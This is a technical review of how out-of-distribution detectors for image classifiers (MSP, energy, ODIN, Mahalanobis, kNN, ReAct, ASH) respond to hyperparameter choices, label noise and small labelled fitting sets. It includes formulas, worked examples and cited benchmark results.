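# How out-of-distribution detectors respond to tuning choices, wrong labels and small labelled training sets

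## What confidence-based detectors compute and what has to be chosen

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). When an image classifier is given something that belongs to none of the classes it has learned, it still returns one of them, often with a high probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%. A detector is meant to catch such inputs before anyone acts on the classifier's answer.

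Most detectors compute a confidence score for each input and reject inputs that score below a threshold. The score is a single number that should be higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. A post-hoc detector adds such a score to an already trained classifier without changing it. Researchers have tested these detectors mostly on image classifiers, and the numbers below are for images unless otherwise noted.

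### Two images and a threshold

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, among them ships, birds and trucks. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, passed one image from each through a CIFAR-10 classifier, for which a house number belongs to no known class. The last layer of such a network produces one number per class, the logit $f_i(x)$, and the softmax function turns the $K$ logits into probabilities that sum to one. The standard baseline score is the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

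$$\text{MSP}(x)=\max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The CIFAR-10 image scored 1.0 after rounding, and the house number scored 0.99. A user who accepts everything above 0.95 accepts both, so the system labels the house number as one of the ten classes.

The energy score starts from the same logits and skips the normalisation. In the sign convention where ID inputs should score higher, it is

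$$-E(x)=T\log\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a temperature, here 1. Now the CIFAR-10 image scored 11.19 and the house number 7.11. With a threshold of, say, 9, the detector accepts the first image and rejects the house number.

At $T=1$ the logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score. The largest logit must therefore have been about 7.10 for the house number and about 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image, and subtracting the energy score removes nearly all of this four-point gap. Liu and colleagues picked this pair to illustrate the difference between the two scores, so deciding which score is better requires comparing them over many images.

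### Counting mistakes over many images

Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and 5 OOD images. Eighteen of the ID images score above 10 and the other two score 6 and 4. The OOD images score 8, 7, 5, 3 and 2.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counted as half. The 20 ID images and 5 OOD images form 100 pairs. The eighteen high-scoring ID images each score higher than all five OOD images, which accounts for 90 pairs. The ID image at 6 scores higher than three OOD images and the one at 4 scores higher than two, which brings the total to 95 pairs and AUROC to 95%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

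FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Here, accepting 19 of the 20 ID inputs requires a threshold of 6. The detector then also accepts the OOD images with scores of 7 and 8, so FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Some papers report the complement, the true negative rate (TNR) at the same threshold, here 60%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the least confident ID inputs, whereas AUROC averages over all of them. If the ID image at 6 had scored 9 instead, FPR95 would drop from 40% to zero, while AUROC would rise by only two points, to 97%. The two measures can also rank scores differently. Over the whole SVHN test, Liu and colleagues report that energy has a much better FPR95 than MSP (35.59% against 48.49%) but a slightly worse AUROC (90.96% against 91.89%).

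Neither measure fixes the threshold that a deployed detector will use. AUROC sums over all thresholds, and FPR95 recomputes the threshold on the test data. If every score in the small example rises by 3, AUROC stays at 95% and FPR95 at 40%, because the order has not changed. But a detector already deployed with a threshold of 6 would now accept four of the five OOD images. Anything that shifts all the scores together, such as retraining the classifier, could cause this without changing the AUROC or FPR95 in the usual benchmark table.

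Practitioners usually set the threshold on ID data alone, so that the detector accepts a chosen fraction of it, typically 95%. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the procedure for a distance-based detector. The user picks a tolerable false alarm rate $\alpha$, computes the distance score for all $n$ reference examples, sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$ as the cutoff. With 50,000 reference images and $\alpha$ at 5%, the cutoff is the 47,500th distance. If the reference images were also used to train the network, new ID images may lie somewhat farther out, and the true false alarm rate may exceed $\alpha$.

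How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how rare OOD inputs are, which AUROC also does not reflect. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 40% rejects 6 of the 10 OOD inputs and about 500 ID inputs at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so about 99% of its alarms are false.

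### ODIN, distances and activation shaping

The other widely used detectors modify the softmax score, measure distances inside the network, or alter its activations before computing a score. Each has settings that someone must choose.

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced, modifies MSP in two places. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, and it nudges every pixel of the input by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the predicted class's probability:

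$$S(x;T)=\max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}},\qquad \tilde x = x-\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\!\left(-\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\right)$$

The score is $S(\tilde x;T)$. Liang and colleagues hoped that the perturbation would raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images, and they found that it often does. They tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.004, and kept whichever of the 210 combinations had the lowest FPR95. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against crops from Tiny ImageNet, another image collection, they chose a temperature of 1,000 and a perturbation of 0.0012, and FPR95 fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3%. The energy score also has a temperature, but Liu and colleagues recommend leaving it at 1 because they found that raising it towards 1,000 made ID and OOD images harder to separate.

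The Mahalanobis detector of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, ignores the logits. It works on the features $h(x)$, the vector of activations that a layer inside the network produces for an input. For every class $c$ one computes the mean $\mu_c$ of the features of the training examples with that label, and then a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how examples of all classes scatter around their own means. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean:

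$$M(x)=\max_c\; -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives less weight to deviations in directions where ID features vary a lot. Lee and colleagues added an ODIN-style perturbation that raises $M(x)$, and they combined the scores from several layers in a weighted sum, with weights fitted by logistic regression on ID and OOD examples.

These additions account for much of the detector's success. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN as the OOD set, the plain formula rejected 54.5% of the OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, compared with 32.5% for MSP and 86.6% for ODIN. With both additions, the Mahalanobis detector rejected 96.4%. Because the additions moved it from below ODIN to above it in this test, readers of a comparison that includes "the Mahalanobis detector" need to know which version the experimenters ran.

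The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) detector drops the assumption that each class forms a single cloud around its mean. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, rescale every feature vector to length one, store the rescaled vectors of the training images, and score a new input by its distance to the $k$-th closest of them:

$$z=\frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert},\qquad \text{score}(x)=-\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert$$

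Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest stored vector. For the number of neighbours, $k$, Sun and colleagues considered ten values between 1 and 5,000 and settled on 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in 100 classes) and 1,000 for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. The best $k$ also depends on how many vectors the detector stores. When it stored vectors from only a random 1% of the ImageNet training images, the best $k$ fell from 1,000 to 10, and FPR95 hardly changed. Whether to rescale the vectors is also a choice, and FPR95 on ImageNet was about 61 points worse without rescaling. ID features tend to be longer vectors than OOD features, so the raw distances between ID features can be large even when they point the same way.

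Activation shaping changes the inputs to the scoring formula but not the formula itself. ReAct (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) is based on the observation that OOD images often produce unusually high activations in a few units of the next-to-last layer. It clips every activation in that layer at a ceiling. The network then computes its logits from the clipped values, and the energy score or another score is calculated as usual. The ceiling is a percentile of the activations on ID data. Sun, Guo and Li chose the 90th percentile, which leaves 90% of ID activations unchanged.

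*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduces ASH, short for activation shaping, which sets the smallest activations of each input to zero, often as many as 90% of them. The variant ASH-P leaves the remaining activations unchanged, ASH-B gives them all the same positive value, and ASH-S multiplies them by a factor that grows with the share of total activation that the pruning removed. Because the cutoff is a percentile of the input's own activations, ASH needs no statistics from the training data. The percentile still has to be chosen, and the best value varied. On ImageNet it was 65 for ASH-B and 90 for ASH-S, while on CIFAR-10 it was 95 for both.

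The contribution of the pruning itself is less settled. Djurisic and colleagues found that zeroing 60% of the activations, with no other change, raised the average AUROC on an ImageNet classifier from 86.17% to 89.04%. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) reports that AUROC falls steadily as more activations are pruned without rescaling, and credits the rescaling for the improvement. In ASH-S, one percentile controls both pruning and rescaling, so varying it cannot separate their effects.

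### Three sets of examples

A detector may draw on three different collections of examples, and papers do not always keep them apart.

The classifier needs a class label for every training example, and every post-hoc detector inherits what the classifier learns from those labels.

Some detectors compute their own statistics from a fitting set of ID examples, usually the network's training images or a sample of them. Of the detectors in the table below, only the Mahalanobis detector needs class labels in its fitting set. Wrong labels can therefore affect a Mahalanobis score through both the network's features and the class means, but they can affect a kNN score only through the features.

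| Detector | What somebody must choose | What it takes from a fitting set |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | nothing | nothing |
| ODIN | temperature, perturbation size | nothing |
| Energy | temperature (usually 1) | nothing |
| Mahalanobis | layers, layer weights, perturbation size | class means and shared covariance; needs class labels |
| kNN | number of neighbours, layer, size of the stored sample | feature vectors; no class labels |
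| ReAct | clipping percentile, layer, score to apply afterwards | a percentile of activations; no class labels |
| ASH | variant, pruning percentile, layer, score to apply afterwards | nothing |

The tuning set is used to make the choices in the middle column. It normally contains both ID and OOD examples, each marked as such, and it is the only one of the three sets that requires OOD data. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each OOD collection for tuning and tested on the rest. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the search was repeated for each OOD data set, so the original method ends up with as many perturbation sizes as there are OOD sets in the benchmark. A deployed detector has only one setting, and the kind of OOD input it will receive is not known in advance.

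Several substitutes can replace real OOD images in tuning. Sun, Guo and Li chose ReAct's percentile on images of pure Gaussian noise. In a second version of their tests, Lee and colleagues replaced the OOD images with adversarial images, which are ID images with small perturbations designed to mislead the classifier. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) remove some classes from the training data, train new copies of the network on the rest and tune the detector to recognise the missing classes as OOD. This approach uses class labels to decide which images to leave out. Mondal and colleagues also note that using noise or adversarial images requires choosing the strength of the noise or perturbation, which developers have mostly picked by hand.

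### Wrong labels, near OOD and far OOD

Label noise means wrong class labels in the training set, and the noise rate is the probability that a label is wrong. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) compares 20 post-hoc detectors under three kinds of label noise. Uniform noise flips labels at the same rate for every class and image, so a cat is as likely to be labelled a truck as it is to be labelled a dog. Class-dependent noise has rates that vary between classes or pairs of classes, so cats may often be labelled dogs and rarely trucks, but every cat image has the same chance of being mislabelled. Human noise comes from real annotators and also depends on the individual image, so a blurred or half-hidden cat is mislabelled more often than a clear one.

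The human labels in Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' CIFAR experiments come from a public re-annotation in which three people labelled each image. For CIFAR-10, the noise rate is 9.01% with the majority vote, 17.23% with one of the three labels picked at random, and 40.21% with a wrong label used wherever an annotator gave one. For each set of human labels, they built two synthetic sets with the same overall noise rate, one with uniform noise and one with class-dependent noise. The class-dependent set also matches how often annotators mistook each class for each other class. A difference in results between the human labels and the class-dependent set therefore suggests that it matters which images were mislabelled. In all of these sets, a wrong label is still one of the known classes. Images that belong to no known class are a separate problem.

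The difficulty of detection also depends on which OOD inputs the test contains. Far OOD inputs differ from the training data in both appearance and subject, like house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles. Near OOD inputs belong to unseen classes that resemble the known ones, like CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier. There is no sharp border between the two, but results can differ greatly. With the same CIFAR-10 network, the kNN detector of Sun, Ming and colleagues had an FPR95 of 2.42% on SVHN and 38.83% on CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and Gimpel found the same effect in text. Using a network trained to tag parts of speech in newspaper articles, MSP separated tweets from news with an AUROC of 80%, but its AUROC was 61% for weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire. An average over several OOD sets therefore depends on the mix of near and far sets, and a detector that looks steady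 on far OOD inputs may not be steady on near ones.

### Three meanings of "robust"

Papers on OOD detection use "robust" for at least three different findings.

In the strictest sense, a detector is robust if its performance barely changes when a setting, the labels or the amount of data changes. A claim of such robustness holds only over a stated range. For example, ReAct's average AUROC on ImageNet stayed between 92.05% and 92.95% as its developers moved the clipping percentile from 85 to 95, but at the 65th percentile it fell to 74.14%, below the 86.17% of the same network without clipping.

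A weaker claim is that a detector stays ahead of a rival when conditions get worse, since its own performance can still fall sharply. Lee and colleagues describe their detector as "more robust" in the choice of its hyperparameters, and it kept its lead over ODIN in their experiments. But with a CIFAR-100 classifier and SVHN as the OOD set, replacing the real OOD images in the tuning set with adversarial images cut the share of OOD images it rejected at the usual threshold from 91.9% to 41.9%. ODIN's share fell from 62.7% to 12.2%.

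The remaining sense applies to a whole group of detectors and requires their ranking to stay the same under the change. Mondal and colleagues show that the order of several leading detectors depended on which OOD collection was used for tuning. A stable ranking doesn't rule out large losses, since the order would stay the same if wrong labels lowered every detector's AUROC by twenty points. A stable ranking is enough for someone who only has to pick the best available detector. Someone who must promise a maximum rate of missed OOD inputs needs the strict sense, for the threshold in use as well as for AUROC.

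## What the formulas predict

We can predict part of how a detector responds to its settings, labels and data from its formula, without training a network. These predictions are exact, but only under assumptions that real networks meet to varying degrees.

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. A new temperature, a wrong label or a shortage of examples can therefore change them only if it changes whether some ID input scores higher than some OOD input.

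### Temperature

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an ID input the logits (6, 5, 1) and an OOD input the logits (3, 1, 1). At a temperature of 1, MSP is about 0.73 for the ID input and 0.79 for the OOD input, so the detector ranks them in the wrong order. At a temperature of 10, the scores are 0.398 and 0.379, so the ID input correctly scores higher. The order switches at a temperature of about 1.64, where both inputs score 0.63.

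To see why, write $\Delta_i$ for the gap between the largest logit and the logit of class $i$. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the largest term gives

$$S(x;T)=\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-\Delta_i/T}}$$

At a low temperature the largest logit contributes 1 to the sum, and most of the rest comes from the smallest remaining gap. The score then orders inputs by the lead of the top class over the runner-up, which is 1 for the ID input and 2 for the OOD input. At a high temperature each term is close to $1-\Delta_i/T$, so all the gaps count equally:

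$$S(x;T)\approx\frac{1}{K-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \Delta_i},\qquad \sum_i \Delta_i = K\,(f_{\max}-\bar f)$$

Here $\bar f$ is the mean logit. At high temperature, the score therefore ranks inputs by their maximum logit minus their mean logit. This difference is 6 − 4 = 2 for the ID input and 3 − 1.67 = 1.33 for the OOD input.

Liang and colleagues derived this expansion for ODIN. They also proved that, without the input perturbation, the detection error approaches a constant as the temperature goes to infinity. For any finite test set in which no two inputs have the same maximum logit minus mean logit, the ranking of the inputs stops changing above some temperature. This explains why they saw little difference between temperatures above 100. The detector is robust to the temperature in that range, but its ranking may still be poor. For example, if an OOD input had the logits (6, 5, 1) and an ID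 input had (3, 1, 1), raising the temperature far enough would turn a correct ranking into a wrong one.

Whether a high temperature helps depends on how the logits of ID and OOD inputs typically differ. Given a photograph of a dog, Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network produced a logit for "cat" close to the one for "dog" and a much lower one for "truck". An OOD image produced one large logit and nine smaller ones close to one another. A high temperature helps in the three-class example, which has the same pattern. But when they tuned one of their CIFAR-100 networks against images of pure noise, the best temperature was 1. With only two classes, there is only one gap between logits, so the temperature can't change how the inputs are ranked.

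At a high temperature, the energy score is approximately $T\log K+\bar f$, so it orders inputs by the mean logit alone. Adding the same number to all of an input's logits leaves the softmax unchanged, so the usual training loss does not directly train the network to produce a higher mean logit for ID inputs. This fits Liu and colleagues' advice to leave the temperature at 1.

A threshold chosen at one temperature cannot be reused at another, even when the inputs' scores stay in the same order. At a temperature of 1,000, the two inputs in the example score 0.3340 and 0.3338.

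### Input perturbation

To first order, ODIN's perturbation changes the log score by the sum over pixels of the gradient times the movement. Each movement has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as its gradient, so the sum is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients, known as the L1 norm:

$$\log S(\tilde x;T)\approx\log S(x;T)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x\log S(x;T)\rVert_1$$

Perturbation raises every input's score, and it raises the scores of inputs with steep gradients most. In the example above at a temperature of 1, the OOD input leads by 0.079 in log score. If the gradient norm were 100 for the ID input and 40 for the OOD input, any perturbation above about 0.0013 would put the ID input ahead. If the norms were swapped, the perturbation would increase the OOD input's lead.

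The benefit thus depends on ID inputs having larger gradients than OOD inputs, a property of trained networks that does not follow from the formulas. Liang and colleagues observed larger gradients on CIFAR-10 images than on most of their OOD sets. But when the OOD inputs were cropped photographs of scenes, the best perturbation size they found for their CIFAR-10 networks was zero.

At a high temperature, ODIN's log score is about $-\log K+D(x)/T$, where $D(x)$ is the maximum minus the mean logit. The gradient of the log score is also scaled by $1/T$, so the detector ranks inputs by $D(x)+\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x D(x)\rVert_1$, which doesn't depend on the temperature. At a temperature of 1,000, the perturbation size $\varepsilon$ is therefore in effect the only setting left to tune.

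These predictions hold only for small perturbations, because the expansion neglects terms that grow with the square of $\varepsilon$. Liang and colleagues attribute the decline they saw at large perturbations to these terms. The limit depends on how sharply the score curves around each input, so it must be found by testing. The same expansion applies to the perturbation in the Mahalanobis detector, with the gradient of $M(x)$ in place of the gradient of the log score.

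### Clipping

ReAct replaces each activation $z$ with $\min(z,\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a ceiling. If the ceiling is higher than every activation, nothing changes. In the networks where ReAct is normally used, activations are never negative, so a ceiling of zero sets them all to zero. The last layer then returns the same logits for every input, so all scores tie and AUROC is 50%.

ReAct can therefore be robust to the choice of ceiling only within a limited range. If some ceiling improves on the unclipped network, AUROC must fall towards the unclipped result as the ceiling rises from that value and towards 50% as it drops. The lowest ceiling that Sun and colleagues tried was 0.06, the 10th percentile of ID activations on ImageNet. With this ceiling, AUROC was 57.55% and the network classified only 1.22% of ID images correctly.

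The width of the good range depends on the activations. Sun and colleagues model an ID activation as a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, with negative values set to zero. Clipping then lowers the average activation by

$$\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-(\tau-\mu)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the distribution function of the standard normal. With $\mu=0.5$ and $\tau=1$, the reduction is 0.042 for $\sigma=0.5$ and 0.198 for $\sigma=1$. Doubling the spread thus makes the reduction almost five times as large. On ImageNet, OOD activations varied more than ID activations and had a longer right tail, which increases the reduction further. Under these assumptions, clipping lowers OOD activations more than ID activations on average.

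The step from activations to scores is weaker. It requires the weights leading to each class to have a positive sum. Sun and colleagues argue that adding a constant to all weights can always ensure this without changing the softmax probabilities. But the addition raises the energy score, which ReAct uses by default, by an amount proportional to the input's total activation. They report that ReAct also helps after such an addition, and that their main experiments do not need the condition. Even when the condition holds, the argument concerns average logits, whereas AUROC depends on how the two groups of scores overlap.

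### Uniform label noise and confidence

Uniform noise at rate $\eta$ spreads the wrong labels evenly over the other $K-1$ classes. If an input belongs to class $c$ with probability $p_c$, its noisy label is $c$ with probability

$$q_c=(1-\eta)\,p_c+\frac{\eta}{K-1}(1-p_c)=\frac{\eta}{K-1}+r\,p_c,\qquad r=1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}$$

A classifier that exactly learns the noisy label distribution outputs $q_c$. If $\eta$ is below $(K-1)/K$, the factor $r$ is positive, and confidence reaches its maximum of $1-\eta$ when the true class is certain. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, $r$ is 0.56 and confidence can't exceed 0.6. A threshold of 0.95 set on a cleanly trained classifier would reject every input if applied to this one.

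Lower confidence does not by itself harm AUROC. The formula for $q_c$ is an increasing function of $p_c$, so the inputs keep their order. A clean confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.57, and one of 0.70 becomes 0.43. If the same relation held for OOD inputs, uniform noise would leave the AUROC of MSP unchanged, but training does not enforce it for those inputs because the training set does not contain them.

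Class-dependent noise can change how inputs rank by confidence, even for a classifier that learns the label distribution perfectly. If annotators mislabel half of the dogs but only 10% of the trucks, a clear photograph of a dog gets a confidence of at most 0.5, and a clear truck gets 0.9. An OOD input that looks somewhat like a truck can then score higher than an ordinary dog. By this reasoning, class-dependent noise should do more damage than uniform noise at the same rate, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues generally found the opposite in trained networks, so reasoning from an ideal classifier leaves out something important.

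The limit of $1-\eta$ applies to a classifier that minimises its expected loss over an endless supply of newly labelled images, so it leaves out memorisation. A real training set is finite, and each image in it has one fixed label. With ten classes and 40% noise, the ideal classifier has an average log loss of 1.55 on such a set. A network that assigns a probability of nearly 1 to whatever label each image carries, right or wrong, has a loss near zero. A large network that trains for long enough can memorise the labels in this way, and its confidence on the training images then approaches 1.

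When a network has memorised its training images, its confidence on new images depends on how it generalises and may well exceed $1-\eta$. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that networks memorise wrong labels mainly in the later stages of training. The limit of $1-\eta$ should therefore describe a network stopped early better than one trained to the end.

### Uniform label noise and class means

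The Mahalanobis detector also uses the labels to compute its class means. Assume that the features stay fixed while the labels in the fitting set become noisy, and that all classes have the same size. On average, a share $1-\eta$ of the images labelled $c$ really belongs to class $c$, and each other class contributes a share $\eta/(K-1)$. With $\bar\mu$ for the overall mean of the features, the expected noisy class mean is

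$$\tilde\mu_c=(1-\eta)\,\mu_c+\frac{\eta}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne c}\mu_j=\bar\mu+r\,(\mu_c-\bar\mu)$$

Label noise multiplies each class mean's distance from the overall mean by the same factor $r$ as before, which is 0.56 for ten classes and 40% noise.

Relabelling also changes the shared covariance. The total scatter of the features stays the same, but it is divided differently between scatter within classes and scatter between class means. Because the noisy means lie closer together, the between-class part shrinks to $r^2$, or 0.31, of its original size, and the other 69% moves into the shared covariance. The detector therefore gives less weight to the directions that distinguish the classes.

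Suppose the true class means are equally far from one another and an OOD input lies at the overall mean. With clean labels, an ID input at its true class mean has a distance of 0 to the nearest mean, and the OOD input has a distance of 1 in suitable units. With 40% noise, the distances measured in the same direction are 0.44 and 0.56, before the common rescaling by the new covariance. The ID input is still closer, but the smaller gap leaves much less room for ordinary variation between images. At 45% noise, the two distances are equal. OOD inputs far outside the cloud of ID features remain far from every mean, so noisy means should matter most for OOD inputs that lie between the classes.

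With fixed features, noisy labels would not change a kNN detector. The features stay fixed if the network learns from clean labels and only the detector is fitted on noisy ones. Usually both use the same noisy labels, so the features change.

### Few labelled examples

Lee and colleagues used features with 512 dimensions in some of their experiments. A shared covariance matrix for such features is symmetric, so it has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 free entries. The detector estimates them from $N$ labelled examples, after subtracting each example's class mean.

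The score needs the inverse of this matrix, which doesn't exist when there are too few examples. Within a class of $N_c$ examples, the deviations from the class mean add up to zero, so they span at most $N_c-1$ directions. Over all $K$ classes, with $N$ examples in total, they span at most $N-K$. If $N-K$ is below 512, the estimated variance is zero in some directions, and the formula would have to divide by zero. For example, ten classes with 40 examples each give at most 390 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 122 of the 512.

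Two common repairs each change the detector. A pseudo-inverse ignores the directions with zero variance, so an OOD input that differs from ID data only in those directions looks normal. Adding a small constant to every variance keeps all directions in use, but someone must choose the constant, and the smaller it is, the more the zero-variance directions dominate the score.

With slightly more than the minimum number of examples, the matrix is invertible but still inaccurate. For normally distributed features, the inverse is on average too large by a factor of about $N/(N-K-513)$, which is about 2 with ten classes and 1,010 examples. If the error were the same in every direction, it would double all squared distances and leave AUROC unchanged, but a threshold set beforehand would be wrong.

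However, the estimated variances are wrong by different factors in different directions. If the true variance is 1 in all 512 directions, the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices, gives the approximate range of the estimates along the principal directions of the estimated matrix. The range is 0.08 to 2.9 with $N-K=1{,}000$, and 0.81 to 1.21 with about 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

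Uneven errors like these can change the order in which the detector ranks inputs. In an example with two directions, each with a true variance of 1, an ID input deviates from its class mean by (2, 1) and an OOD input by (1, 3). Their squared distances are 5 and 10. If the estimated variances are 2 and 2, the squared distances become 2.5 and 5, and the order stays the same. If the estimates are 0.4 and 2, they become 10.5 and 7, and the detector ranks the OOD input as more normal than the ID input.

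The class means are less sensitive to a small training set than the covariance is. When the covariance is known, a mean estimated from $N_c$ examples has an expected squared Mahalanobis distance of $512/N_c$ from the true mean, or 12.8 for 40 examples. A typical ID input has a squared distance of 512 from its own class mean. The accuracy of a class mean depends on the number of examples in that class, whereas the covariance estimate pools all classes, so its accuracy depends on the total number of examples.

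For the kNN detector, the distance from the input to the $k$-th nearest of $n$ stored vectors estimates the radius that encloses a share $k/n$ of the ID features. Storing 1% of the vectors and dividing $k$ by 100 leaves this share unchanged but makes the estimate noisier. The share actually enclosed varies by a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 3% for $k=1{,}000$ and 32% for $k=10$. But in a space of many dimensions, the share grows very quickly with the radius. If the features locally fill 20 dimensions at a roughly even density, a 32% error in the share means an error of less than 2% in the radius. This may be why Sun, Ming and colleagues could store only 1% of the ImageNet vectors with almost no loss.

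The CIFAR-10 setting, $k=50$ out of 50,000 stored vectors, encloses 0.1% of the ID features. With fewer than 1,000 stored vectors, even $k=1$ encloses more than 0.1%.

All these results assume that the network stays the same while the fitting set shrinks. A network trained on few labels also learns different features and makes more mistakes.

### Mistakes by the classifier

Wrong labels and small training sets both lower the classifier's accuracy, and accuracy enters AUROC directly. Draw an ID input $X$ and an OOD input $O$ independently. Then

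$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(S(X)>S(O)\big)+\tfrac12 P\big(S(X)=S(O)\big)$$

With probability $a$, the accuracy, the classifier labels $X$ correctly, and otherwise it makes a mistake. Because the draws are independent, the correctness of $X$ does not affect the distribution of $S(O)$. The law of total probability, applied to both terms, gives

$$\text{AUROC}=a\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct vs OOD}}+(1-a)\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect vs OOD}}$$

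The first part compares only correctly classified ID inputs with OOD inputs, and the second compares only misclassified ID inputs with OOD inputs. The identity holds for every score and every finite test set. In the earlier example with 20 ID images and 5 OOD images, suppose the classifier misclassifies the two ID images with scores of 6 and 4. The detector correctly ranks all 90 pairs that include a correctly classified ID image and 5 of the 10 that include a misclassified one. The total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, as before.

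Suppose a detector separates correctly classified inputs from OOD inputs with an AUROC of 0.93, and misclassified inputs from OOD inputs with an AUROC of 0.50. Its overall AUROC is then 0.91 at 95% accuracy and 0.80 at 70%. Each percentage point of accuracy lost lowers the overall AUROC by 0.0043, even though the detector still separates correctly classified inputs from OOD inputs equally well. If a detector can't tell misclassified inputs from OOD inputs, its overall AUROC at 70% accuracy can't exceed 0.85, even if it separates all correctly classified inputs from OOD inputs perfectly.

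A value near 0.50 for the second part is realistic for MSP, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found, because a network tends to have low confidence on both misclassified ID images and OOD images. A detector can also raise its AUROC through this part alone, by giving misclassified ID images higher scores. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) use the same split in *ImageNet-OOD* and conclude that newer detectors' gains on earlier benchmarks come from this effect, not from better detection of OOD images. Giving misclassified images higher scores makes a detector worse for users who also want it to catch the classifier's mistakes.

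FPR95 doesn't split as simply, because its threshold depends on the mixture of correctly and incorrectly classified ID inputs. If 30% of ID inputs are misclassified and have the lowest scores, the threshold that rejects 5% of ID inputs falls among the scores of the misclassified inputs.

The identity is exact, but predicting AUROC from accuracy also requires the two parts to stay constant when the classifier changes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ImageNet classifiers that had the same architecture but different training methods. Averaged over 21 detectors, AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76%, the standard network's accuracy, and then declined slightly. If the two parts had stayed constant, with the higher value for correct inputs, AUROC would have kept rising.

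## Robustness tests by the developers of detectors

We cannot work out from the formulas how wide the range of good settings is in a trained network, so researchers who introduce a detector usually measure it. They vary one setting, hold the others fixed and record how AUROC or FPR95 changes. This takes little compute for a post-hoc detector, because the network stays the same and only the scores change.

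### Temperature and perturbation in ODIN

Liang and colleagues varied ODIN's temperature and perturbation size on three networks trained on CIFAR-10. They published the results only as curves, which show the plateau at high temperatures and the decline at large perturbations mentioned above. In another test, they reported exact values for two perturbation sizes.

In that test, they tuned ODIN on 1,000 images from one OOD collection and then measured FPR95 on the others. For a DenseNet, a type of network with many connections between layers, six of the seven collections led to identical results. The settings that Liang and colleagues list for those six are a temperature of 1,000 and a perturbation of 0.0014. The seventh collection consisted of crops from LSUN, a set of scene photographs, and for it they list the same temperature with no perturbation. If the tuning again chose the listed settings,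 the results compare these two perturbation sizes:

| OOD images | MSP | ODIN, no perturbation | ODIN, perturbation 0.0014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| iSUN (scenes), resized | 37.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 |

The values are FPR95 in percent. Most of ODIN's advantage over MSP on this network comes from the temperature. On the resized Tiny ImageNet images, the temperature lowers FPR95 by about 26 points and the perturbation lowers it by another 7, but on the cropped LSUN images the same perturbation raises FPR95 by almost 6 points.

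Liang and colleagues conclude that the choice of tuning images "appears to be unimportant". That is reasonable if the aim is to beat MSP, since ODIN did so in every comparison with either setting, but it is too strong for a user who needs a particular error rate. When tuned on cropped LSUN images, the detector missed 14.9% of resized Tiny ImageNet images instead of 7.5%. On a Wide ResNet, another type of network, it missed 32.9% instead of 25.5%.

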